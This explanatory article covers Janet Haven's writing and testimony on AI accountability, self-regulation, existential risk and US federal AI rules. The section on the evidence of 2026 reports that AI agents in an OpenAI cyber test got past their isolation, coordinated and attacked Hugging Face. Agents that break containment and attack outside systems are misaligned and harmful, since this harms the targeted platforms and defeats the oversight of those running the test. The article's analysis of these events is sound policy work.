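# Janet Haven's op-eds, interviews and talks on AI accountability

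## Who is Janet Haven, and what did she argue before ChatGPT?

Janet Haven is the executive director of Data & Society, an independent American research institute that studies how data-driven technology and automation affect people. In op-eds, interviews, talks and statements to government, she has argued that public authorities should set the rules for artificial intelligence and that anyone who breaks them should face consequences. From 2022 to 2025 she sat on the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts that advises the US president. She came to the subject through start-ups and philanthropy.

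### From Budapest to the advisory committee

Haven left college in the mid-1990s and moved to Central Europe, where she worked in technology start-ups. She told the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2023), a professional society for computer scientists, that she had wanted to watch both the spread of liberal democracy after the Soviet collapse and the arrival of the commercial web. By the early 2000s, when she was living in Budapest, she no longer thought the spread of liberal democracy was inevitable. In 2002 she joined the Information Program of the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network that George Soros founded, and she stayed in philanthropy for 14 years.

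At first her work there supported human rights and good-government groups that wanted to use technology, for example to open up tightly controlled media. As the harms of data-driven systems became easier to see, she says, she came to think that technology itself needed governing. She gave this account twenty years later and may have simplified it, but it fits what she was already saying in 2020. She criticised foundations then for having promoted technology as a cure for social problems since the early 2000s, roughly when she became a grant-maker.

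She moved to Data & Society in 2016, two years after technology researcher danah boyd publicly launched it. Haven was first its director of programs and strategy, according to her speaker page for the 2021 FWD50 conference, *Janet Haven* (2021). She was running the institute by September 2019.

In April 2022, the U.S. Department of Commerce appointed Haven to the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC). She was one of the committee's first 27 members, named after Congress provided for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Twelve members worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Anthropic, and a thirteenth came from the software industry's trade association. The committee could only recommend policy. In Data & Society's *Janet Haven Appointed to the National AI Advisory Committee* (2022), Haven said she hoped to help build an agenda that "ensures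 meaningful democratic control over artificial intelligence". She later led the Rights, Trust and Safety working group, as chair according to Data & Society's biography of her and as co-chair according to an agenda from NAIAC (2024).

### What the record consists of

Haven's public statements are scattered and mostly short. She has contributor pages at Tech Policy Press, Lawfare and Brookings, and has published in *The Hill* and *The Chronicle of Philanthropy*. Her record also includes conference talks, panels, written statements and podcasts, including a 73-minute interview on Technically Human (2023). Much of her writing is co-written. Data & Society's *Policy Engagement* (2024) lists three op-eds by her, all with co-authors, while a written statement to the US Senate is hers alone. Readers often can't tell which sentences in a joint piece began with Haven, so it is safest to credit everyone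 who signed.

Haven wrote as an individual, not on behalf of the advisory committee. She, the AI entrepreneur Liz O'Sullivan, the law professor Frank Pasquale and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, signed *Member Perspective* (2023) as individual members. The same four people made up the working group that wrote *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023), a proposal about the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risk. It carried a notice that the opinions were not those of the full committee.

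### Accountability, self-regulation and the sociotechnical view

Haven's arguments rely on three terms, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a state agency buys software that decides whether people still qualify for a disability benefit. In a test on 10,000 old files, the software gets 97 per cent right. The agency then uses it on 200,000 people a year. At the same error rate, it makes 6,000 wrong decisions a year, and if half of those are wrongful refusals, 3,000 people who qualify lose the benefit.

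How badly they suffer depends on things the test did not measure. Two offices can run the same software with the same score. One has a caseworker telephone each person before payments stop, and catches most of the mistakes within a week. The other stops the money at once, sends a letter with no reasons, takes four months to hear an appeal, and has already dismissed the caseworkers who might have noticed something wrong. If the old files contain few people with irregular earnings, the errors could also fall mostly on those people while the average still looks good.

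Haven calls AI "sociotechnical", meaning that nobody can predict a system's effects from its technical properties alone, so researchers have to study it together with the people and institutions around it. She told ACM that a sociotechnical approach also means asking whether a technology suits the problem at all, and how it would work alongside non-technological solutions.

As Haven uses the term, accountability requires rules from a public authority, a way to enforce them, and consequences for whoever breaks them. In the benefits case, the software company can say that its product met the contract, and the agency can say that it relied on the company. An accountable system would settle beforehand which of them is responsible. A law might entitle people to reasons for a decision and to continued payments during an appeal, a court or regulator could enforce it, and the agency or the company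 would be liable for a breach. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a report first published in 2021 and not written by Haven, centres on a similar idea. It finds impact assessments promising because they connect an account of a system's harms to a way of finding out who must put them right. It also warns against reducing assessment to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics.

Under self-regulation, companies set their own standards and judge their own compliance. Here the software company would choose the test, run it and announce that it had passed. Haven calls it critical that companies adopt good practices voluntarily, but she argues that this is not enough when a company can leave other people to bear the consequences of its mistakes.

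The sociotechnical view makes regulation slow and expensive. If harm depends on the setting, a regulator cannot approve a product just once, because somebody has to look at each office that uses it. Human caseworkers also make mistakes, and 97 per cent might well be better than they manage. So the example shows that an accuracy score isn't enough to decide whether the agency should use the software. This is a weaker claim than saying the agency should have kept it out, and much easier to defend.

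### The 2020 case against technological fixes

Only a handful of Haven's public statements on AI remain from her years at Data & Society before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The earliest is a 2019 conference session, *Embrace complexity*, for which an abstract survives. In it, she promised case studies and "emerging governance approaches", and asked how to protect innovation while respecting human dignity. The abstract is about "ethical AI" and doesn't mention enforcement or penalties, but a conference abstract is weak evidence of her views.

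Haven's fullest statement from this period came in November 2020, in a Knight Foundation collection on democracy and philanthropy. In *Philanthropy's Techno-Solutionism Problem*, Haven and danah boyd (2020) criticized "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology is the key to fixing democracy. Their main examples came from criminal justice. Police forces had adopted body cameras with little research showing they would make officers more accountable. Courts had begun to guide bail and sentencing decisions with risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing. Haven and boyd argued that the scores relied on biased and unverified data, and that people were jailed because of them with no legal way to challenge them.

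The charge of bias is more disputed than they suggest. One of their sources was a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into a risk score used in Florida. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had marked Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The company behind the score replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either group. Researchers then proved that an imperfect score cannot meet both standards of fairness when the two groups reoffend at different rates, so whether it is biased depends partly on which standard one uses.

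Haven and boyd's complaint about legal recourse does not depend on that choice. They overstate it, since a defendant can contest a bail decision. But the defendant may be unable to inspect the software behind the decision if its maker claims trade secrecy, a problem discussed in a law review article they cite. This is the strongest part of their case and the closest to what Haven later asked for.

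Haven and boyd blamed technology companies for profiting from the sale of these systems to public bodies, regulators for staying silent, and foundations for funding the idea that technology solves social problems while growing richer from technology shares. They asked foundations to help create "hard accountability" for the technology industry and for philanthropy itself. They argued that foundations should leave building new technology to others and fund research into its social effects, advocacy, and work on policy and enforcement. As an example of how social effects were neglected, they pointed to a bill before Congress that proposed $100 billion for the National Science Foundation and listed ten priority topics, none of them about the social impacts of technology.

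Haven and boyd's argument has two main weaknesses. First, they did not say what hard accountability would consist of, and left the organisations they wanted foundations to fund to define and enforce it. Second, their request to funders may be sensible, but they stood to benefit if funders agreed, because Data & Society was one of those organisations. They asked for longer grants and for money to cover running costs, citing a MacArthur Foundation study that put the real cost of administration at 29 per cent of programme spending, when many funders capped it at 10 to 15 per cent.

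A shorter version appeared in The Chronicle of Philanthropy as *Philanthropy Must Rethink Its Support of Technology Solutions That Harm Democracy* (2020), two years to the day before ChatGPT's release. It added a more practical idea, that foundations could refuse any technology that had not been rigorously assessed with the communities it would affect, and could publish their reasons. A foundation can do this without waiting for a law. But its refusal binds nobody else, and the essay conceded that big technology companies would keep building anyway.

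### Two minutes at the Federal Trade Commission

In September 2022 Haven spoke to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, which could make binding rules. It was considering rules on commercial surveillance, the collection and use of people's data for profit. The agency's chair, Lina Khan, explained at its public forum on 8 September that it had been pursuing offenders case by case and wanted to know whether it needed rules for the whole market, according to the transcript, *Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rulemaking* (FTC, 2022). Members of the public could speak for two minutes each, according to the FTC's notice of the event (2022).

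In *Janet Haven Addresses the FTC's Forum on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), remarks she drafted with her colleagues Jake Metcalf and Serena Oduro, Haven argued that openness from companies was necessary but would not be enough. The harms she named were discrimination, bias, and people's inability to contest how companies sort and judge them by their data. She said the companies that collect the data and make the decisions were responsible, but did not name any.

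Haven wanted the FTC to start by pushing for universal reporting requirements for developers of AI products. The reports would be similar to "model cards", which describe what a model is for and how well it performs, and "datasheets", which record where a dataset came from. Auditors could check these documents, but she said they would mean little unless the people affected could challenge decisions, demand changes to abusive systems and get redress. She also asked the FTC to give the public a say in how companies build these products, and suggested environmental impact assessments as a template.

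That comparison is awkward for her. US environmental law requires a federal agency to study the effects of a major project and generally to take public comments, but the agency may then approve the project even if residents object. If the aim is to go further than disclosure, this process goes only part of the way, because it consists largely of disclosure and consultation. Haven did not say what the FTC should add to it.

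To write a rule, the FTC had to show that a practice was unfair or deceptive and also that it was prevalent. Its staff had asked speakers for evidence on this, and Haven offered none, though she had only two minutes. Eight staff members, not including Haven, wrote the institute's longer submission that November, Data & Society's *Response to the FTC's Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2022). They urged the FTC to go ahead with rules, and to make companies give researchers access to their data so that outsiders could measure the harm. Khan left the agency in early 2025 without proposing a rule.

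Still, the remarks are much more specific than the 2020 essay, in which Haven asked foundations to support accountability in general. She was now asking a regulator for reporting duties, audits and redress. In both texts she was concerned with AI that scores, sorts and monitors people, and she discussed neither chatbots nor human extinction.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Four weeks after the forum, in October 2022, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which became the main reference point for Haven's later proposals. It sets out five protections that people should have from automated systems. In the invented benefits case they would work roughly like this:

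- Safe and effective systems: the agency tests the software before using it, keeps checking it afterwards, and withdraws it if it fails.
- Protection from algorithmic discrimination: the agency looks for groups that the software wrongly refuses more often than others, and corrects the problem.
- Data privacy: the agency collects only the information it needs for the decision, and people have a say in how it uses that information.
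- Notice and explanation: claimants learn that software played a part in the decision, and why it came out as it did.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: claimants can opt out of the automated process where appropriate, and can reach a person who is able to fix a mistake.

The last two come close to what Haven had asked the FTC for. But the Blueprint was not binding. It created no new legal rights, so nobody could sue under it, and no agency or company had to follow it, though existing civil rights and privacy laws still applied. By Haven's own standard, it had the content of good rules but lacked enforcement and consequences. Federal agencies did not get binding rules until the White House budget office issued a memo in March 2024.

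Data & Society had close ties to the Blueprint. Later in October, Data & Society (2022) announced that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Blueprint while advising the White House, was joining its board. On the advisory committee, Haven, O'Sullivan, Pasquale and Ballantyne pressed their colleagues to base the committee's work on a rights framework like the Blueprint, and by April 2023 they were making the case in their own statement. They wrote that the committee needed core values that would hold up as the technology changed, and that it could not confine itself to immediate and tactical problems.

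## Why does she reject self-regulation and doomsday risk as the basis for AI policy?

Outside the committee, Haven spent much of 2023 arguing that AI policy should not be based on companies' promises or on existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss. She accepted that a catastrophe was possible, but disputed how much of lawmakers' attention it deserved.

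### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk. Haven and her colleague Jenna Burrell replied on 3 April in Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023). They called the letter "a clever bit of rhetoric" and argued that its signatories, even the well-meaning ones, assumed the industry should write its own benchmarks for what society will accept. Their larger complaint was that a few private companies were choosing AI's direction for everyone, and that both hype and talk of catastrophe hid this. They wanted government rules, starting with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and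 backed by real enforcement.

Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a post on a philosophy news site, includes the letter's full text, and one passage fits the charge well. During the pause, the companies and independent experts would jointly write safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. No public authority would write or approve the protocols, and nobody had settled who would pick the experts.

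But the charge of self-regulation is wrong as a description of the whole letter, because the signatories also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. They wanted new regulatory authorities, a system of auditing and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes. They also wrote that decisions about the future of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which fits Haven's own views.

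Haven and Burrell could have made the better objection that the pause would not have affected software that decides benefit claims or guides bail decisions. It covered only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, and the signatories said plainly that they did not want a pause on AI development in general. The liability they asked for, however, might eventually have applied to such software.

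In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month AI pause why they had signed. The two MIT students emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. Many wanted to push regulators into acting, and none thought that AI could be left entirely to the free market. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line and signed anyway. The signatories' worries included disinformation, lost jobs, the power of a few companies and the treatment of low-paid content moderators, and overlap a good deal with Haven's. The sample is small and self-selected, so it is weak evidence about the 50,000 people who had signed by then.

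The interviews also offer some support for Haven. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone with a chance to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would let researchers or ethicists get in the way. If they are right, a company that is careful on its own will fall behind its competitors, and voluntary commitments would fail even if every company made them in good faith.

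### Making harm expensive

Haven's more general reason for distrusting voluntary restraint is that companies can leave other people to bear the consequences. She told ACM in an interview of 5 December 2023 that government can change companies' incentives by defining which harms society will not allow and making those harms more expensive to cause than to prevent.

Suppose that properly checking the invented benefits software would cost its maker $2 million a year and spare claimants $10 million in debts, evictions and missed medical care. The checks are clearly worth it, but the company would pay for them while claimants bear the losses. If a law makes the company compensate claimants, checking costs it less than skipping the checks. But if only a tenth of the losses lead to compensation, the company expects to pay $1 million, and skipping the checks is profitable again. This is why Haven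 insists on enforcement as well as rules.

The argument is weaker for harms so large that nobody could pay for them. A company cannot compensate anyone after a catastrophe that bankrupts it, and it cannot compensate customers who have died, so the threat of paying later does little to prevent such a catastrophe. Haven's comparison of AI to food, transport, energy and housing suggests a remedy, because regulators in some of these industries step in before the public uses the product. For example, an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers.

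She also told ACM that society is fixated on what it can automate and fails to ask what it should. People hand a task to a machine simply because the machine can do it, she said, even when this puts others at risk. She drew on Meredith Broussard's 2018 book *Artificial Unintelligence*, whose term "technochauvinism" means much the same as the techno-solutionism that Haven and boyd had criticized in 2020. In the benefits office, the question of whether to automate comes before any test of accuracy, because the agency might do better by hiring more caseworkers.

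Haven worried that the focus on regulation, particularly "through the lens of existential risk", was crowding out this conversation. She said regulation will not reach many of AI's effects, a notable concession given that regulation is her main demand. On work, for instance, she wanted the public to look past the fear of robots taking jobs and consider what AI does to people who keep their jobs, such as those whose employers use software to watch and manage them.

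### The statement to the Senate

The next day she made her case to Congress, at the eighth in a series of forums on AI held by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. The forum was about "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bengio, Russell, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Madry of OpenAI gave statements, according to *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office.

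*Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023) opened with harms that she said AI was already doing to Americans. She said it was damaging workers' jobs and economic opportunity, using too much water and energy, and contributing to racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about social and medical benefits, and civil rights abuses in policing and the courts. Her footnotes lead to concrete cases, including a 2019 paper in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues about software that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much patients would cost instead of how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, the software ranked them below white patients who were equally sick. Researchers could measure this harm and explain its cause.

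Haven contrasted such harms with doomsday threats, which she called "by definition, unprovable and unfalsifiable". Her examples were a sentient superintelligence beyond human control and a "hyper-powerful machine that finds and attacks vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure". She treated both as thought experiments. She wrote that a doomsday situation "is, to be sure, a risk", but opposed making it lawmakers' main or only concern. She added that most Americans were concerned about AI in hiring, health care and privacy, and that Congress should respond to its constituents. However, polls of voters' concerns are poor evidence of how large a risk is.

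It is partly right to call doomsday risk "unfalsifiable." Nobody can refute the prediction that AI will one day cause a disaster, because it could always happen later, and anyone who waits for proof will get it too late. But researchers can test many of the steps that could lead to one, such as whether a model can break into computers or help someone make a poison.

To show that evaluation works, Haven pointed in her own statement to researchers who had tested whether generative AI could create new poisons and bioweapons, and so understood better how a model "might present an existential threat to safety". She cited a chemistry experiment by Daniil Boiko and colleagues, who had used language models to synthesise ibuprofen. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist who had signed the pause letter, brought up the same work with Struckman and Kupiec. He worried about how freely people could use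 these models and feared that others could use the method for something lethal. A threat that researchers can probe in a laboratory is not unfalsifiable by definition. Haven could have argued more defensibly that nobody can test sweeping forecasts but that people can test for specific dangerous abilities, which would have fitted her demand for mandatory testing much better.

Her comparison with nuclear weapons has a similar problem. She argued that politicians of the last century were right to fear a nuclear apocalypse because they had clear evidence of what the weapons do to people, and that nothing equivalent existed for AI. That evidence came from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and test explosions. Nobody had seen a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders had to judge the danger of one from these much smaller events, without waiting for it to happen. The nuclear case therefore supports acting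 on partial evidence. There was much less evidence for AI risk in 2023, which is a fair reason to give the risk less weight but not to call it unprovable.

### Rules for present and future harms

Haven also argued that Congress could address both kinds of harm at once. A law aimed at present harms would require companies to test systems before release, assess their likely effects, report their findings and keep a human involved in decisions. The same requirements would also reveal new dangers. For instance, if developers had to disclose the sources of a model's training data, they and policymakers could identify what to exclude so that the model did not produce instructions for chemical weapons. She thought these requirements could also help guard against AI hijacking critical infrastructure.

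Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned about humans losing control of advanced AI, disagreed. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he argued that future general AI systems will be different and that the policy approach of the past fifty years will not work for them. He expected people to lose control of the future to such systems.

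Haven's argument is stronger on institutions. An agency with inspectors, a right to see documents and the power to stop a product can use them against any danger. Tests designed for one danger are much less useful for another. An audit for discrimination compares how often software refuses claims from different groups, so it would not show whether a model could attack a power grid. Human review helps when a caseworker has an hour to read a file, but far less when thousands of programs act at once. A check before release also comes too late if the danger arises while the developer is still building the system. Haven did not describe the additions her rules would need for general-purpose models.

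She did propose refusal, which means choosing not to use an AI system, or to stop using it, when testing finds it unsafe, ineffective or in breach of people's rights. She called it "an irreplaceable policy lever" for people worried about existential risk too. A hospital or housing office that refuses a bad tool protects its patients or tenants from it. Preventing extinction this way is harder because one careless developer might be enough to cause it, so refusal would have to bind everyone able to build the system. The pause letter proposed something like this for training, without waiting for a system to fail a test. Haven had rejected the letter eight months before she proposed refusal, because of who would be in charge.

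### Alignment and public participation

Alignment, the other subject of the forum, usually means making an AI system behave as its developers intend. Haven objected that a system can be perfectly aligned with a bad purpose. Suppose the benefits agency wants to cut spending and orders software that turns down every doubtful claim. Software that does this reliably is aligned, and making it more reliable makes things worse for claimants. Haven's own example was social media, where she said the unregulated pursuit of profit had harmed elections and trust in government. She also doubted that humanity, being so diverse, has one "best outcome" for a system to align with.

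This is correct, but it doesn't make the technical work less necessary. Even if a legislature chose a good purpose by perfectly democratic means, it would still need software that followed that purpose. Bourgon fears systems that escape everyone's control, and consulting the public about values does nothing to prevent that.

Haven wanted Congress to make developers consult communities at every stage from a system's design to its retirement. In certain cases, she wrote, companies might have to put public input ahead of their business interests. She cited research finding that well-run participation improves decisions. But consulting a chatbot's users, who may number hundreds of millions and want contradictory things, is harder than consulting the tenants of one housing authority, who can meet in a room. Haven did not say, then or in her remarks to the FTC the year before, who would speak for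 those users or when a company would have to put public input first.

### Other sceptics at the forum

Some people doubted doomsday claims without supporting Haven's policies. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, was as wary of those claims as Haven in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). Omaar compared talk of "God-like AI" to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. But experts disagreed about AGI and policymakers could not know who was right, so Omaar concluded that policymakers had to contend with the risk.

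The proposal that followed was for a research institute modelled on the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI). It would agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it, and plan whom to alert if anyone built it. Companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report what they knew. Omaar preferred this to an international panel like the one on climate change, because AI safety research was so young that any consensus might be brittle.

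The plan is weak by Haven's standards, because a company that had built AGI could decline to take part. But it does make someone responsible for looking for AGI, and it assumes that tests could detect it, which is hard to reconcile with calling the whole subject unfalsifiable. Omaar proposed nothing on the present harms that Haven put first.

In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained, much as Haven did, that people predicting the end of humanity offered little or no data. But he also warned that their predictions could lead to misguided regulation that stifled innovation. The lack of evidence for doomsday is therefore not enough to support Haven's call for regulation. Her case depends on the evidence of present harm, which is much stronger than the evidence for doomsday, and it would stand even if the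 doomsday scenarios were well supported.

### The evidence of 2026

Later events have weakened Haven's claim about evidence. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages during an OpenAI test of hacking ability in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* put Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

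Neither finding shows that AI will end humanity, and an attack on Hugging Face is not equivalent to an attack on a power grid. But in 2023 Haven treated a machine that finds and attacks vulnerabilities as a thought experiment, and by 2026 researchers were ranking models on much of that ability. The Hugging Face attack also shows a limit of testing before release, one of her main safeguards, because the agents attacked during a test.

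The same episode supports her view of self-regulation. The investigators from METR, an independent AI evaluator, worked at OpenAI because the company let them in, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to worry about that.

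Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research group, makes an argument that Haven might also make. In the institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Khlaaf argues that basic engineering practices would have prevented the break-in, and that talk of machines with intentions lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. Khlaaf is right that OpenAI is responsible, but a company can be careless with a dangerous system, and its carelessness matters more as the system becomes more capable.

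Haven does not appear to have publicly revised or defended her 2023 claim since. Data & Society still presses for public rules. In October 2026 it joined the Roosevelt Institute (2026), a think tank, in announcing three residents who would study how policy should shape investment in generative AI. The announcement's call for democratic control "rather than private self-regulation" came from Roosevelt's president, Elizabeth Wilkins.

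## Which government rules did she say would make AI accountable?

Haven's own proposals began with tools that already existed. In June 2023 Schumer launched a framework for AI legislation and said that the Senate was "starting from scratch". Haven and Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, disagreed in *The Hill*. Haven and Friedler (2023), in *The Senate doesn’t need to start from scratch on AI legislation*, argued that researchers, agencies and lawmakers had already done much of the work. Friedler had worked on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights at the White House, so she was partly recommending her own work. Their main examples were these:

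| Tool | What it did or would do | Status in mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Set out five protections, with practical steps towards each | Voluntary |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Helped organisations assess a system's technical and social risks | Voluntary |
| Executive Order 14091 | Told agencies to use their civil rights powers against algorithmic discrimination | Binding on agencies |
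| Health department rule | Would prohibit discrimination through clinical algorithms | Proposed |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | Would limit how companies collect and use personal data | Bill |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Would make companies assess automated systems that affect important decisions | Bill |
| Stop Spying Bosses Act | Would let the Labor Department oversee surveillance at work | Bill |
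| EU AI Act | Would regulate AI used in the European Union, including American products | Under negotiation |

Only the executive order was binding in the United States, and it applied to agencies, not companies. So Schumer was close to right about the law, though wrong about the ideas. The privacy bill cleared a House committee 53 to 2 in 2022 but never reached a floor vote, which suggests that disagreement in Congress was a bigger obstacle than a shortage of draft bills.

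The NIST framework is also a weaker foundation than the op-ed implies. Friedler and the law professor Andrew Selbst point out in their law review article *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) that the framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. An organisation that tolerates a lot of risk can therefore follow the framework and do almost nothing.

### Biden's executive order

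President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which carries out the president's policies for running federal agencies, published a draft memo on how those agencies could use AI. On 16 November, Friedler, Haven and Chen (2023) welcomed both in *How the AI Executive Order and OMB memo introduce accountability for artificial intelligence*. Brian Chen was Data & Society's policy director.

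They wrote that the two documents mandated "hard accountability", a phrase that Haven and boyd had left undefined in 2020. This time the phrase referred to some specific measures: agencies would enforce civil rights law against algorithmic discrimination, developers of the most advanced models would report safety tests to the government, and agencies would have to stop using risky AI that lacked minimum protections.

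They liked the memo better than the order. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about national defence, to make companies test their models, so the tests covered dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Companies did not have to test for discrimination, a harm for which Haven had much better evidence. Friedler and colleagues also objected that the order relied only on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and that its thresholds for model size seemed to come from a policy paper by OpenAI and others. They wanted the memo's wider range of safeguards to apply to companies.

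Two of the limits they noticed turned out to be important. The next president could undo everything, and the order set no requirements for cities and states that receive federal grants. The invented benefits office belongs to a state, so its claimants would have gained nothing directly from the order, even if federal money paid for their benefits.

### The memo of March 2024

OMB issued the final memo on 28 March 2024. Haven (2024) called for cautious optimism the next day in *The OMB Memo Shows That AI Can Be Governed*. She thought the memo showed that the government could already set enforceable rules for AI, written in consultation with the people those rules affect.

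From 1 December 2024, federal agencies would have to evaluate AI that affected people's rights or safety before using it, and reject it if the risks were too great. She had recommended this kind of refusal to the Senate less than four months before it became federal policy.

Haven drew three principles from the memo:

- The government has a duty to check its decisions to use AI on people, because a democracy is bound to protect their rights in a way that even a well-meaning company is not.
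- "Tech can't fix the tech", so agencies have to evaluate a system where they use it and consult the people it is likely to affect.
- Some uses are more dangerous than others and need closer attention.

She also said that, after the memo, the government would need people who could run evaluations, record the results and handle civil rights complaints. Outsiders would need to monitor whether agencies obeyed the memo and whether its methods worked. Most of all, Congress would need to pass laws, because the memo covered only federal agencies and could influence companies only through what the government bought.

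Her main worry was the chief AI officer each agency had to appoint. This person would promote AI in the agency and enforce the rules on it, with broad discretion over how to apply them. Haven said this would be "perhaps the weakest part of the policy" if the job went to someone who did not prioritize rights and safety.

Another weakness, which she did not mention, was that the memo created no rights for the public. OMB stated this in a footnote, and it meant that a person harmed by an agency could not sue under the memo. Everyone with the power to enforce it worked for the president. By Haven's own definition of accountability, the memo had detailed rules, but it relied on the government to enforce them on itself, and the main consequence for an agency was having to switch a system off.

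### A benefits claim under the memo

Suppose a federal agency, instead of a state one, buys the invented benefits software to decide 200,000 cases a year. Under Young (2024), *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the memo that OMB's director Shalanda Young signed, the agency would go through roughly these steps:

1. It classifies the software. The memo presumes that AI deciding who gets government benefits affects rights. Only the chief AI officer can decide otherwise, after a written risk assessment, and must tell OMB within 30 days.
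2. It assesses the likely effects, including what it hopes to gain, who could lose, and whether the data suit the task. At this point it should notice that its old files contain few people with irregular earnings.
3. It tests the software in realistic conditions and compares results across demographic groups. Officials who did not help develop the software review the evidence. If the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency should not use it.
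4. It consults claimants and takes account of their answers.
5. Once the software is running, it trains staff, monitors results and reviews the system at least once a year. It tells people when AI has contributed to a refusal, and where practicable offers them a human review and a way to opt out of the software.

OMB set no maximum error rate, so the agency using the software could accept 3,000 wrongful refusals a year if its officials judged the benefits large enough. It would then depend on notices and appeals to correct them.

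Now suppose the agency has only 40 caseworkers left, each able to decide 1,000 claims a year. If 30 per cent of claimants opt out, the caseworkers would have 60,000 claims to decide, 20,000 more than they can handle. The chief AI officer could then waive the right to opt out because honouring it would impose "undue hardship on the agency". The officer would have to justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB, publish a summary and renew it every year, but would not need OMB's approval. An agency that only wanted more time to comply did need OMB's approval.

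Claimants would keep their notices and appeals but could no longer avoid the software. The agency might have caused the hardship itself by dismissing caseworkers, and the person granting the waiver would also be responsible for promoting AI. Haven was worried about this sort of discretion.

### What replaced the memo

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and on 3 April OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21. In the White House's announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

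This concern has some merit. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that agencies and their suppliers can struggle to reconcile AI guidance with existing government purchasing rules. Delay can also hurt people. If the benefits software would cut a four-month wait to one month, claimants face the longer wait for every extra month the assessment takes. *Memo 25-21* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policies, requires agencies to consider the effects of not using AI as well as of using it, which is a sensible addition.

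Most of the earlier structure remained. Agencies still had to test "high-impact" AI, assess and monitor its effects, provide human oversight and appeals, and stop using systems that did not comply. They also kept their chief AI officers and public lists of AI uses, but had a new deadline of April 2026.

The changes mainly weakened protections for individuals. OMB dropped the requirement to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, as well as their right to opt out. It also removed every mention of equity and bias, and narrowed the duty to correct unfair results so that it focused on discrimination that was already illegal. Trump separately told the government to stop treating "disparate impact" as discrimination. Under this legal theory, a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. Friedler and Selbst consider the theory especially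 important for algorithms.

Two other changes gave agencies more flexibility. Small, temporary pilots no longer had to meet the minimum requirements. An "appropriate agency official" could now decide that a system on the presumed list was not high-impact, as long as the official notified the chief AI officer in writing. The agency generally had to publish a summary of the decision and the reasons for it, but no longer had to report it to OMB unless OMB asked.

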